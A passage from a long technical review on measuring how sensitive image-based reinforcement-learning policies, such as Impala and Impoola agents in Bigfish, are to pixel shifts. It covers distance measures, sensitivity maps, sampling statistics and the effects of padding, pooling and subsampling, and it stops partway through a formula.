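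Redundant actions can also make a count of top actions misleading. A policy might give 0.25 to "left" and 0.10 to each of the seven actions that keep the fish still. Its top action is "left", although the fish stays still 70% of the time. On 43% of steps in Bigfish, the most probable action of Keshari's agents did not belong to the most probable group of equivalent actions. However, Schaul and colleagues found that redundant actions made little difference to how often the top action of Atari agents changed during training. Giving the agents all 18 actions in every game barely affected the rate, and most of the changes were not between equivalent actions.

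The groups may be wrong, because a five-step test can miss effects that appear later and random play may never reach the situations in which two actions differ. In Starpilot, agents that chose the most probable group and then the most probable action within it scored 3.2 points less than ordinary greedy agents. The difference could be chance, but Keshari takes it as a hint that the groups combined some actions that matter to a trained agent. Equivalence can also depend on the state, since pressing "right" at the right-hand border may be the same as staying still. Using one set of groups for the whole game is safer for a shift test, because the base and shifted images then have the same categories.

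### Agents that output values

Some agents have no action probabilities. A deep Q-network (DQN), for example, estimates the total future reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Trumpp and colleagues trained both DQN and PPO agents, but their maps show only the PPO policies.

For a greedy agent, the total variation in a single frame is 1 if the top action changes and 0 if it does not, so its average is the rate at which the top action changes. A little random exploration barely changes these values. If the agent acts at random 2.5% of the time, as the DQN agents of Trumpp and colleagues did at the end of their exploration schedule, a changed top action gives an L1 distance of 1.95 instead of 2.

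This rate needs a baseline, because the top action of such agents is unstable even without a shift. Schaul and colleagues found that, on Atari games, a single learning update changed the top action of one common type of DQN in about 9% of states. In Pong, the rate was still about 5% late in training, when performance had stopped changing. A shift that changes the top action in 10% of frames may thus have no more effect than one more training update. Averaging over several saved versions of the agent would make the result less dependent on when training stopped.

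Softmax turns the estimated action values into probabilities, but the spread of those probabilities depends on the scale of the rewards. Values of 10.2 and 10.0 become probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. If every reward were ten times larger, the values would be 102 and 100 and the probabilities 0.88 and 0.12, although a greedy agent would still choose the same action. The experimenter therefore has to choose a softmax temperature, and the sensitivity score depends on that choice.

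The margin between the two highest action scores avoids this by showing how close a decision was. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses it to guarantee that small changes to an image leave the chosen action the same. The action scores of its network can never change by more than the largest change in any single input value, so the top action stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than half the margin. This guarantee is of little use for shifts, because moving a dark fish over a pale background by even one pixel changes some pixels by the full contrast between fish and background. Reporting the margin alongside each change of action would still separate near ties from clear reversals, at least within one network.

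### Continuous actions

A robot's policy often outputs a normal distribution for each motor command, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. For two such distributions the KL divergence has an exact formula:

KL = ln(σ₂/σ₁) + (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)/(2σ₂²) − 1/2

If the commands are independent, their divergences add. When both distributions have the same standard deviation, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2σ²), and the total variation is 2Φ(|μ₁ − μ₂|/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

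Suppose a shift changes the mean steering command from 0.1 to 0.3. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the KL divergence is 0.5 nats and the total variation is 0.38. With a standard deviation of 0.5, they drop to 0.08 and 0.16, so a policy whose actions are widely spread scores low here too. When a policy outputs several commands and the shift doesn't change their standard deviations, Pedley and colleagues show that the total variation is at most the distance between the means divided by √(2π) times the smallest standard deviation. In the first case this limit is 0.40, just above the exact value.

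Some continuous policies are deterministic. Any change in the command then gives a total variation of 1 and an infinite KL divergence, so neither measure can distinguish a small change from a large one. The alternative is to measure the change in each command directly and divide it by that command's range. A change of 0.2 is 10% of the range for a steering command between −1 and 1, but only 1% for a speed between 0 and 20 metres per second. Without this scaling, the choice of units would determine which command affects the score most.

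*Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025) measures "policy consistency" by the KL divergence between action distributions. The simulated robots trained against a plain background and were then tested with new colours or moving videos behind them, so the measure concerns changes of scenery rather than shifts. The paper's method had the lowest divergence of those compared, partly because its training penalises the KL divergence between the action distributions for the original image and an altered copy. The rewards are therefore more independent evidence. In the hardest video setting, adding the penalty to a version of the method that already had a related term for estimated values raised the average reward from 733 to 819.

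The penalty was less reliable without that other term. Adding only the penalty to a standard learning algorithm raised the average reward under recoloured backgrounds from 411 to 561, but on the two-legged walking task the reward fell from 255 to 165, with wide variation between runs. A penalty on divergence rewards agreement between the two distributions whether or not the shared action is good, and a policy can also reduce the divergence by spreading its actions more widely.

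## How scores become a sensitivity map

### The digit experiments of 2017

Kauderer-Abrams devised the sensitivity map to find out why convolutional classifiers can recognise an object in different parts of an image. Researchers had two main explanations. One was that each value in a feature map depends on a larger area of the image in deeper layers. The other was pooling, which shrinks a feature map by keeping a single value, such as the largest, from each small block.

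The test images came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Kauderer-Abrams centred each digit in a 40×40 black frame and shifted it horizontally and vertically by every combination of whole pixels from −10 to +10, which gives 21×21 = 441 images per digit. A trained network outputs ten scores for each image, one per digit class. Kauderer-Abrams measured the change as the Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between the scores for the shifted digit and those for the centred one.

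Because some networks produce larger scores than others, Kauderer-Abrams divided each distance by the median distance between the scores of images from different classes. If that median is 20 and a shift moves the scores by 5, the normalised distance is 0.25. At a distance of 1, the shift changes the scores as much as switching to an image from another class typically does. Kauderer-Abrams then averaged the maps of many test images of the same digit, on the grounds that they were extremely similar.

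The first experiment compared five small networks:

- one convolutional layer without pooling
- one convolutional layer with one pooling layer
- two convolutional layers without pooling
- two networks with two convolutional and two pooling layers, arranged in different orders

Kauderer-Abrams trained each network design once on 50,000 centred digits and once on 50,000 shifted ones, made by moving each of 12,500 digits to four random positions. The two training sets were the same size, so extra data could not explain a difference between the results. All the networks classified 98% to 99% of test digits correctly.

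Every network trained on shifted digits was less sensitive than every network trained on centred ones. Even a single convolutional layer without pooling, trained on shifted digits, was less sensitive than a network with two convolutional and two pooling layers trained on centred digits. Among the networks trained on centred digits, the number of layers had no clear relation to sensitivity. Among those trained on shifted digits, deeper networks were less sensitive, but the mix of layers made no visible difference. A second experiment varied the filter size in a network with four convolutional layers. Filters five pixels wide gave lower sensitivity than filters three pixels wide, but the choice of training images again had a larger effect.

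These results do not show that architecture is always secondary, because all of these networks flattened their feature maps and none used global average pooling, the change that distinguishes Impoola from Impala. In *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Mouton, Myburgh and Davel (2021) tested a network for small colour photographs that had global average pooling and no layers that shrink the feature maps. Its top answer never changed when they shifted the picture within the frame. They also confirmed that training on shifted digits makes networks less sensitive to shifts. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the most sensitive network trained this way scored 0.97, while three of the same designs trained on centred digits scored between 0.25 and 0.45 for shifts of up to 10 pixels.

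A sensitivity map therefore depends partly on the training images. Bigfish's training images already include fish in many positions, and a policy trained on fewer levels could have a different map even with the same network design.

### The radial function

To compare many networks in one plot, Kauderer-Abrams reduced each map to a curve, the radial translation-sensitivity function. It gives the average score at each distance from the centre of the map:

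R(r) = mean of M(Δx, Δy) over all cells with √(Δx² + Δy²) = r

where M(Δx, Δy) is the value of the map at that offset. Few cells lie at exactly the same distance, so in practice it helps to round the distances to whole pixels.

The curve does not show how sensitivity varies with direction. In a map that extends 8 pixels each way, four cells lie exactly 8 pixels from the center, one each to the left, right, top and bottom. Suppose one policy scores 0.8 for the two horizontal shifts and 0 for the two vertical ones, while another scores 0.4 for all four. R(8) is 0.4 for both, although the vertical shifts do not affect the first policy. Kauderer-Abrams found that most of the digit maps varied with direction, and called the radial function a rough metric for that reason.

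A square map also distorts the radial curve. Of the 289 cells in a map that stops at ±8, 92 are more than 8 pixels from the centre, all towards the corners. Beyond 8 pixels, the curve therefore includes no purely horizontal or vertical shifts, and it can bend simply because the mix of directions has changed. Plotting the map's middle row and middle column beside the radial curve would show both problems with little extra work.

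### Later maps of image classifiers

Lee, Yang and Wang (2020), in *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?*, found patterns that a radial curve would not show. They placed 200 cut-out objects on a white 224×224 image, moved each to every possible position, and compared the outputs of networks trained on a large photograph collection. An object 75 pixels wide requires 22,500 images. When they measured from the top left corner, the outputs stayed more similar after horizontal shifts than after vertical ones. This difference remained when they trained a network without randomly flipping the training photographs left to right, which they had suspected was the cause.

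Their maps also had a fine grid pattern, so neighbouring offsets could give noticeably different values. An experimenter who tried only every fourth offset to save time could miss such a pattern or mistake it for a smooth trend.

The starting position also affects the scores. For ResNet-50, Lee and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.961 when they compared every position of a large object with the centre, and 0.945 when they compared it with the top left corner. Part of the reason is that an object can travel further from a corner than from the centre. In the Bigfish test, the player can start anywhere in the central 22×22 pixels. An eight-pixel shift to the right moves it from column 21 to 29 in one frame and from column 42 to 50 in another, counting from zero, but both scores go into the same cell of the map. If a policy changes its behaviour at one particular column, averaging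 over starting positions spreads that change across many offsets.

A map can show accuracy instead of distance. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, trained classifiers on objects at the left of a black canvas and tested them at 19×19 points across it. Most networks that started from random weights recognised the objects only near the trained position. Networks first trained on a large photograph collection were accurate over much more of the canvas. First training networks on simple images scattered across the canvas often worked too, which supports Kauderer-Abrams's conclusion about training data. A policy test cannot easily use accuracy, because a game frame does not come with a correct action.

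Myburgh and colleagues used maps to measure a network's sensitivity after the last convolutional layer and at the final output. They were surprised to find that the fully connected layers in between reduced sensitivity more than the convolutional layers had. For these comparisons they replaced Euclidean distance with cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size of the values. Both measures closely followed the change in classification accuracy.

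### The procedure for a policy

For Bigfish, the foreground-only shift and the L1 score lead to this procedure:

1. Let trained agents play many episodes. Keep frames in which the fish satisfy the placement rules, and record which episode each frame comes from.
2. For state i, draw the fish over a background to make the base image. Run the policy network on it and store the action probabilities p_i(a).
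3. For every horizontal offset Δx from −8 to +8 and every vertical offset Δy from −8 to +8, draw the fish again at the new position over the same background. Run the unchanged network and store the new probabilities q_i(a).
4. Compute the L1 distance between p_i and q_i for each offset to get the score s_i(Δx, Δy).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for all N states, then average the scores separately for each offset: M(Δx, Δy) = (1/N) Σ_i s_i(Δx, Δy).
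6. Plot M as a grid of 17×17 = 289 coloured cells.

The middle cell must be zero because it compares the base image with itself. Any other value points to an error, such as a random component left on in the network.

The test takes little computation compared with training, so computation is a poor reason to use only a handful of states. A thousand states require 289,000 images, about 1% of the 25 million frames on which Trumpp and colleagues trained each agent in the easy setting.

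### Which states go into the average

If each agent supplies its own frames, two maps can differ because the agents reach different situations. A strong Bigfish player survives long enough to grow large, while a weak one spends most of its time as a small fish among predators. Testing every network on the same pool of frames, collected from all the agents, removes this source of difference. Mouton and colleagues similarly compared classifiers using only images that every network classified correctly before the shift, which makes the comparison fair but favours easy images.

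The experimenter should also state whether the frames come from training levels or unseen ones. Trumpp and colleagues argue that lower sensitivity may help agents on unseen levels, so a map from unseen levels is more relevant to their argument. They do not specify which levels or agents their frames came from.

Kauderer-Abrams could justify averaging because the maps for a given digit were similar. Bigfish states have no such classes, and the policy may respond to a shift differently when its fish is beside food than when it is beside a predator. One could draw separate maps for states where the nearest fish is edible and states where it is dangerous, though the published method does not yet include this. If the two maps look alike, a single average describes both.

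### Averaging before or after the distance

Step 5 averages the distances from each state. Averaging the action probabilities over states first, and then taking one distance, can hide almost any amount of sensitivity. Suppose a shift moves 0.3 of the probability from "left" to "right" in one state and the same amount from "right" to "left" in another. Each state has a score of 0.6, so the average score is also 0.6. But the mean probabilities of "left" and "right" have not changed, so the distance between the averaged distributions is zero.

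Averaging the changes before measuring distances never gives a higher result than averaging the distances, because changes in opposite directions cancel. The same problem arises when averaging over backgrounds or over networks from different training runs. The experimenter should compute a score for every combination and average only the scores.

### Mean or worst case

A mean also hides rare failures. *Translation Insensitive CNNs* (2019) tests classifiers on the eight possible one-pixel shifts and reports both how often a shift changes the answer and the share of images for which at least one of the eight does. If 5% of all shifts change the answer, that share can be anywhere from 5%, when the same images fail under every shift, to 40%, when each failure affects a different image.

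For a policy, the corresponding worst-case score is the average, over states, of each state's highest score among its 289. It can exceed the brightest cell of the map, because each cell averages the scores for a single shift. Suppose one state scores 1.0 for a shift of eight pixels to the left and 0 for every other shift, while a second state scores 1.0 only for a shift of eight pixels to the right. The brightest cells of the map are then 0.5, but the average worst case is 1.0.

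The worst case never falls as the range of offsets grows, so it should be reported with that range. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) plots a classifier's accuracy under the most damaging shift against the maximum shift allowed. A similar curve for a policy would complement the radial function. The mean better summarises typical behaviour for an agent that meets each arrangement of fish once. The worst case matters more if a single wrong move has serious consequences.

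### A shared colour scale

Plotting software often fits the colours to the highest and lowest values in each map. A map whose scores reach 0.1 then looks as intense as one whose scores reach 1.0. Maps that readers will compare need the same colour scale, with its numbers printed beside them. A scale covering the full range from 0 to 2 is consistent but may make every map look dark, so the highest value among the compared maps is usually a better upper limit.

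The direction of the scale also varies between papers. Kauderer-Abrams used brighter cells for lower sensitivity, as did Myburgh and colleagues, while Trumpp and colleagues used bright yellow for higher sensitivity. A bright patch therefore has opposite meanings in the digit maps and the Bigfish maps.

### Frames from one episode are not independent

Because successive frames are so alike, a large sample can contain little information. A standard formula from survey sampling estimates the equivalent number of independent frames:

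n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of frames, m is the number from each episode, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two frames from the same episode. With 1,000 frames from five episodes and a correlation of 0.5, n_eff is about 10. One frame from each of 1,000 episodes would count as 1,000.

*Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a sample for a different measurement, which estimates which parts of an image influence a policy. The paper averages over every observation in five full episodes. Readers therefore know how large the sample was, but five episodes may cover only a few kinds of situation. The Bigfish frames come from different episodes, which reduces this problem, but readers cannot calculate n_eff without knowing how many frames there were.

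An experimenter can allow for the remaining dependence by drawing whole episodes at random with replacement, recomputing the map, and repeating this perhaps a thousand times. The range of the results shows how much each cell depends on which episodes were in the sample. Versions of the same arrangement of fish with different backgrounds stay together when episodes are resampled, because they are not separate situations.

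### Spread over states and training runs

Each map should come with the spread of scores over states, such as the standard deviation or the 10th and 90th percentiles at a few offsets. A mean of 0.2 could come from a score of 0.2 in every state, or from 2.0 in a tenth of the states and zero in the rest. Lee and colleagues also report spread, giving the standard deviation over their 200 objects next to each average similarity.

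Using more states makes the map of one trained network more precise, but it doesn't show how the map would differ after another training run. Training depends on a random seed, a number that determines the initial weights and other random choices, and different seeds can produce agents that behave differently. In another application of reinforcement learning, *Why2Speak* (2026) measured behavioural dependence in three runs with the same reward objective but different seeds, and obtained 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110. Each result was statistically significant on its own, but the sign changed between runs, and the variation between runs was larger than the difference between the two objectives under study.

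*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends reporting the variation between seeds with standard deviations or tolerance intervals, which estimate the range containing most agents. A confidence interval describes only the uncertainty in the mean. The paper also states that five runs are almost always too few for strong claims. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites an analysis of one Atari benchmark in which comparing average scores from five runs per game gave false positives more than half the time. Both warnings concern game scores, and nobody has published a comparable estimate for sensitivity maps.

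Trumpp and colleagues ran their experiments with five seeds per game, but they do not say whether each Bigfish map shows one network or an average of five. They also report no spread for the maps.

If all five networks of each design have maps, a simple check is to average each network's scores and compare the two groups. Suppose every Impoola network scores lower than every Impala network. If the design made no difference, the chance of a separation this complete, in either direction, would be 2 in 252, or about 0.8%, because there are 252 ways to divide ten networks into two groups of five. With three networks per design, as in several of the classifier studies, the chance would be 2 in 20, or 10%.

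## Why image networks respond to absolute position

Suppose a fish moves eight pixels to the right in the input image. In a convolutional layer, the response to the fish moves eight pixels to the right as well. For a single row of pixels, the layer computes

y[t] = Σ_j f[j] · x[t − j]

where x is the row of pixels, f holds the filter's weights and y is the feature map. If the content moves d pixels to the right, x[t − j] becomes x[t − d − j], and the new feature map is y[t − d], which is the old one moved by d. Convolution is therefore equivariant to shifts, apart from effects at the image border. Most of the sensitivity to position comes from other steps between the image and the action probabilities.

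### Flattening and global average pooling

Let m[c, i, j] be the value at row i and column j of the last feature map in channel c. After flattening, each unit in the next layer computes

h = b + Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j W[c, i, j] · m[c, i, j]

where b is a constant and W holds a separate weight for every position in every map. If the content moves one column to the right, a value that used to meet W[c, i, j] now meets W[c, i, j + 1]. If those two weights are 0.5 and −0.3, a feature with the value 2 used to add 1.0 to the unit's output and now subtracts 0.6.

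Global average pooling first replaces each map by its mean over all N positions:

e[c] = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_j m[c, i, j], and then h = b + Σ_c V[c] · e[c]

Moving a feature within the map changes which term of the sum contains it, but not the sum. Substituting the first formula into the second shows that this is a special case of flattening in which every position has the same weight, V[c]/N. Impala's last layers could therefore learn to ignore position, but only if training made the weights for all 64 positions equal. Training adjusts the weights for a position only when features occur there, so Impala can have the same difficulty as Charniak's single-layer policy, which had to learn about each stretch of wall separately.

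At the width that Trumpp and colleagues used for most experiments, Impala's layer after flattening has about 1.05 million of the network's 1.44 million parameters, or 73%. The corresponding layer in Impoola has about 16,600 parameters, or 4% of a much smaller total.

A network that averages each feature map over the image can still respond to direction. A Bigfish policy has to distinguish food to the player's left from food to its right, and the layers before the averaging can combine nearby features into one that responds to "small fish to the right of the player". The average of that feature map shows that this arrangement occurs somewhere in the image, but not where.

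Flattening does not always make a network highly sensitive to shifts. Myburgh and colleagues compared the last feature maps for a digit and for its shifted copy. The shift was still visible in the maps, but the fully connected layers had removed much of its effect. They suspected that the digits were so easy that these layers could memorise the shifted versions. When they removed the padding so that the last maps became smaller, sensitivity changed little until the maps shrank to a single cell, and then it fell sharply. A single cell leaves the next layer no positions to weight separately, and global average pooling has the same effect.

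Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, kept the pretrained convolutional layers of VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, and replaced the fully connected layers after flattening with global average pooling and one small layer. Across shifts of up to 50 pixels, the average relative loss of performance fell from 0.09 to 0.05. The remaining loss shows that averaging the last feature maps is not enough for full invariance.

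### Subsampling

Networks shrink their feature maps by subsampling, which means keeping only some of the positions. Max-pooling in pairs, for example, keeps the larger value of each pair. The table shows what this step and the averaging after it do to a row of eight values.

| Shift | Row of features | Largest value of each pair | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0.5 |
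| One position | (0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 2, 0) | 1.0 |
| Two positions | (0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0.5 |

Without a shift, both 2s fall into the same pair. A shift of one position splits them between two pairs, so the value 2 appears twice in the output and the average doubles. A shift of two positions puts them back into one pair.

Zhang explains this by splitting max-pooling into two operations. The first takes the maximum of each pair of adjacent values, including overlapping pairs, and its output shifts with the input. The second keeps every other result, always starting from the same position, so after an odd shift it keeps the results it would otherwise have dropped. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) gives the example of a row of values 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Its pooled values are 1, 3, 5 before a shift of one position and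 2, 4, 6 after it, so shifting the old output cannot reproduce the new one.

The example with pairs is a simplification, because Impala's pooling windows are three positions wide and move two positions at a time. With these windows, the two-position feature in the table would give an average of 1.0 after all three shifts, but the average for a one-position feature with the value 2 would still alternate between 0.5 and 1.0.

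Signal engineers call this problem aliasing. Samples that lie too far apart miss fine detail, and the result depends on where they fall. Azulay and Weiss prove that the sum of a feature map stays the same when the image shifts, provided that the map moves with the image and no layer skips positions. This also holds with subsampling if the features vary slowly enough for the remaining samples to determine the values in between. Otherwise, only shifts by a multiple of the total subsampling factor are certain to leave the sum unchanged. For one classifier with a factor of 60, that is one in 3,600 whole-pixel shifts.

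### What subsampling predicts for Impala and Impoola

Impala and Impoola each contain three pooling steps that halve the resolution, so their total subsampling factor is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If the image shifts by eight pixels, all three steps sample the same parts of the content as before, and the last feature maps move by exactly one cell. Impoola's averages should stay the same, but Impala multiplies the shifted features by different weights, so its output can change.

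Smaller shifts can change the values in the feature maps as well as their positions. A four-pixel shift lines up with the first two pooling steps but not the third. A two-pixel shift lines up only with the first, and an odd shift lines up with none. Impoola's output can therefore change after a one-pixel shift even if it stays the same after an eight-pixel shift.

If subsampling were the only cause, Impoola's sensitivity map would be zero in the nine of its 289 cells where both offsets are −8, 0 or 8. These cells are the centre, the four corners and the middle of each side. The theory does not predict how high the other scores would be.

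The prediction is exact only if the whole picture moves. In the Bigfish test the background stays still, so the features along a fish's outline can change. Scores for eight-pixel shifts can then be above zero even without border effects. A dip at those shifts would still suggest that subsampling contributes to the scores.

Experiments on classifiers show this kind of pattern. Zhang measured how well the feature maps of a VGG network follow a shifted image. The maps followed the image perfectly up to the first subsampling step. After that step, they matched perfectly only for shifts of an even number of pixels, and each further subsampling step doubled the spacing between the shifts that matched perfectly. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues also found a regular pattern in the sensitivity that remained after global average pooling, and traced it to the pooling steps. The fine grid in the maps of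 Lee, Yang and Wang may have the same cause.

### Repairs for subsampling

Zhang's remedy, BlurPool, smooths the values before dropping any. In the table's example, averaging each overlapping maximum with its neighbours, using weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, gives a final average of 0.75 for all three shifts. In a deep network the match is only approximate, because later layers process the smoothed values nonlinearly. On a large photograph collection, ResNet50 gave the same answer for two different shifts 2.1 percentage points more often with the strongest of Zhang's filters. Accuracy rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, depending on the filter.

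Chaman and Dokmanić's method keeps whichever set of alternate positions has more energy. In the example, one set holds the values (0, 2, 0, 0) and the other (2, 2, 0, 0), so the method keeps the second, and the average is 1.0 wherever the feature lies. Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026), in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, replace ordinary subsampling with a calculation whose reference point moves with the image content. Their networks gave the same answer in 100% of the shift tests on three collections of small images, but their proof covers only wrap-around shifts.

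### Padding as a position signal

A 3×3 filter centred on an edge pixel also covers positions outside the image. Most networks fill these positions with zeros, which is called zero padding, to keep the feature map the same size as its input. A row of four values shows how this reveals position. Suppose a filter copies every value one position to the left. The row (0, 3, 0, 0) becomes (3, 0, 0, 0), with an average of 0.75. But if the 3 starts in the first position, its copy falls outside the row, and the output is all zeros. The average therefore depends on where the 3 starts, even without subsampling.

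Three such consecutive layers would remove any feature that starts within three positions of the left edge. A deep network can therefore contain features that depend on distance from the border, and averaging them does not remove this dependence.

Two groups independently published evidence of this effect in 2020. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) froze the weights of networks trained to classify photographs, then trained one small extra layer to predict each pixel's horizontal position from the frozen features. On new photographs, the rank correlation between predicted and true position was 0.74 for VGG-16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152. The extra layer scored only 0.01 when it worked directly from the photographs. With the ResNet features, it reached 0.99 on black images, which contain no objects to reveal position. Removing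 the zero padding from VGG-16 made the prediction much worse. A follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), found that zero padding encodes more position information than the other common ways of filling the border.

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, placed identical patches in the top left or bottom right corner of an image. A network with one 5×5 filter, zero padding and global max pooling, which keeps the largest value in the whole map, learned to tell the two corners apart perfectly. They then added wider and wider black borders to test how far from the image edge networks could still do this. A ResNet-18 trained for the task still succeeded with the patches 128 pixels from the edge, but a network whose features each depend on only 33×33 pixels failed far from the edge.

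Kayhan and van Gemert's colour experiment shows that a network may use absolute position even when the task does not require it. The networks had to decide whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In the training images, one order always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. The networks were then tested on images with the same heights as in training and on images with the two heights swapped.

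| Border handling | Accuracy, heights as in training | Accuracy, heights swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrap-around padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Wider zero padding ("full convolution") | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Without padding, the network relied entirely on height. Leaving out the padding does not help because the filter then covers edge pixels fewer times than central ones. Full convolution makes the zero border wide enough for every filter weight to pass over every pixel, so it treats all positions equally. As Kayhan and van Gemert point out, a network should use absolute position if position really distinguishes the classes. Using it is a problem when position and class are linked by accident in the training images.

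ResNet-18 gave the same answer for two random diagonal shifts of an image in 86.4% of cases with neither full convolution nor BlurPool, 88.4% with full convolution, 88.3% with BlurPool and 90.0% with both. The combined gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that padding and subsampling are largely separate causes of sensitivity to shifts.

### How far the border's influence can reach

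The receptive field of a feature is the part of the input image that can affect its value. It grows from layer to layer:

r_new = r_old + (k − 1) · j

where k is the width of the layer's filter or pooling window, and j is the distance in image pixels between neighbouring cells of the layer's input. Each of Impala's pooling steps doubles j.

In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp and colleagues calculate the receptive field of the convolutional layers that Impala and Impoola share. The first convolution has a receptive field 3 pixels wide, and the pooling step after it widens this to 5. The other four convolutions in the first block add 4 pixels each, for a total of 21. The second block extends the field to 61 pixels and the third to 141, about 2.2 times the width of a 64-pixel image.

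A receptive field of 141 pixels extends 70 pixels to either side of its centre, and no two pixels in a 64-pixel row are more than 63 apart. Every cell of the last feature maps can therefore receive signals from all four borders. This is a theoretical limit and does not show how strong those signals are. But it means the Bigfish protocol cannot rule out a border effect by keeping the player near the middle of the image.

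### Position can survive the averaging

In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) studied how position information gets through global average pooling. They placed a small photograph in one square of an otherwise black grid and trained a network to identify the square. Global average pooling produced one channel for each square, and these channels were used directly as the network's prediction. The network was right 100% of the time on grids of up to 7×7 squares with each of three kinds of padding.

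The network had learned channels that respond only when the photograph is in a particular part of the image. Global average pooling discards the map's coordinates, but the average of such a channel still reveals the photograph's position. When the researchers randomly shuffled the channels before a final classification layer, accuracy on the 7×7 grid fell to 21% with zero padding. They trained these networks to report position, so the result shows that position information can survive global average pooling. A game-playing network may use that information much less.

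The drone planner described in *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner* (2026) appears to rely on this signal. It predicts possible flight paths from different parts of an image. Its developers had expressed each prediction relative to its own direction so that the network would not need to know the position. Removing this step barely affected performance, which they attribute to zero padding because it already "leaks absolute position". They cite earlier work for this explanation and do not report testing the drone network without padding.

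### What training adds

Training determines how strongly a network's output depends on the position information that the network's design lets through. In Kauderer-Abrams's digit experiments, training on shifted digits reduced sensitivity more than any change to the layers. Azulay and Weiss add that this kind of training reduces sensitivity to shifts only in images similar to those the network has seen. A policy trained on shifted copies of one set of levels might therefore remain sensitive to shifts on levels that look very different.

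Training can also penalise the effect of a shift directly. Islam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on two crops of each photograph and penalised the difference between the two crops' features after global average pooling. On a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, this raised the share of answers that stayed the same under random shifts of up to eight pixels from 70.1% to 85.6%. BlurPool reached 78.2%. Accuracy stayed at 72.6%. On a much larger photograph collection, the share of unchanged answers rose by less than one percentage point.

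Klee and colleagues studied why training on randomly shifted images, known as random-shift augmentation, helps agents that control simulated robots. The agents' views already kept the important objects near the centre, so there was little need to learn about new positions. They measured equivariance in the convolutional layers as

M = average over images x of sim( F(T(x)), T′(F(x)) )

where F computes the feature maps, T shifts the image by one to four pixels, and T′ shifts the feature maps by the corresponding distance. If the layers halve the resolution, a four-pixel shift of the image corresponds to two cells in the feature maps. The function sim is cosine similarity. To measure invariance, they left the second set of feature maps where it was.

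On a task in which a simulated arm reaches for a target, the agents trained with random shifts had clearly higher equivariance in the last convolutional layer than those trained without, and much higher invariance. These two properties usually conflict, because a feature map that moves with the image does not stay the same, but both can rise if the features are smooth. A single spike has a cosine similarity of 0 with a copy moved by one cell, while a broad bump with the values 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 has a similarity of 0.84. The feature maps of the agents trained with random shifts did look smoother.

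Smoothness explains only part of the benefit. Blurring the last feature maps, or randomly switching off most of their values during training, matched random-shift augmentation on some tasks but not on others. Adding BlurPool without augmentation made little difference to performance. Klee and colleagues note that too much smoothing makes object positions less precise in the features. Their invariance measure covers only the feature maps, not the later layers that determine the action, so it cannot replace a sensitivity map of the policy.

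The learning algorithm may also matter. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained one network with PPO and another with DQN to solve a maze. The networks were identical except for their output layers, and both succeeded. The researchers then compared the internal activations for every pair of positions in the maze.

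DQN gave similar activations to positions that are equivalent under a symmetry of the task, such as matching places in two mirrored branches, whereas PPO did so for positions with the same best action. These groupings overlap little, because 30% of all pairs of positions shared a best action but only 5% of those were also equivalent under a symmetry.

DQN and PPO differ in how they collect training data as well as in their learning objective. To separate the two effects, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third algorithm that estimates action values, like DQN, but learns only from its current behaviour, like PPO. Its activations followed the symmetries, as DQN's did, which suggests that the objective is the main cause of the difference. The same difference between PPO and DQN appeared in a pole-balancing task and in Pong, although DQN's activations followed the symmetries less strongly there,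 particularly in Pong.

These symmetries are reflections and matching branches of a maze, so the results do not show which algorithm would be less sensitive to pixel shifts. In the maze, 62% of the symmetric pairs shared a best action. In Bigfish, a shifted scene in open water is equivalent to the original and normally has the same best action, so both algorithms encourage the policy to treat the two scenes alike.

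## The Bigfish maps and whether low sensitivity explains better scores

Trumpp and colleagues mapped the sensitivity of six PPO networks on Bigfish. All six contain Impala's convolutional layers but differ in what comes between those layers and the fully connected ones. The results rank the networks' sensitivity in words and give no numerical scores, so they don't show how much more sensitive one network is than another.

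### The six networks and their maps

At double width, Impala flattens its 64 feature maps of 8×8 cells, while Impoola averages each one. The other four networks are variants that help to show why averaging works:

- Average pooling to 2×2 averages each quarter of a map separately, so the next layer still receives a rough location.
- Global max pooling keeps only the largest value in each map.
- Depthwise convolution computes a weighted sum of each map, with weights that the network learns.
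- A fourth convolutional block shrinks the maps to 4×4 before flattening.

The depthwise variant is closely related to Impoola. For each map c it computes

d[c] = Σ_i Σ_j w[c, i, j] · m[c, i, j]

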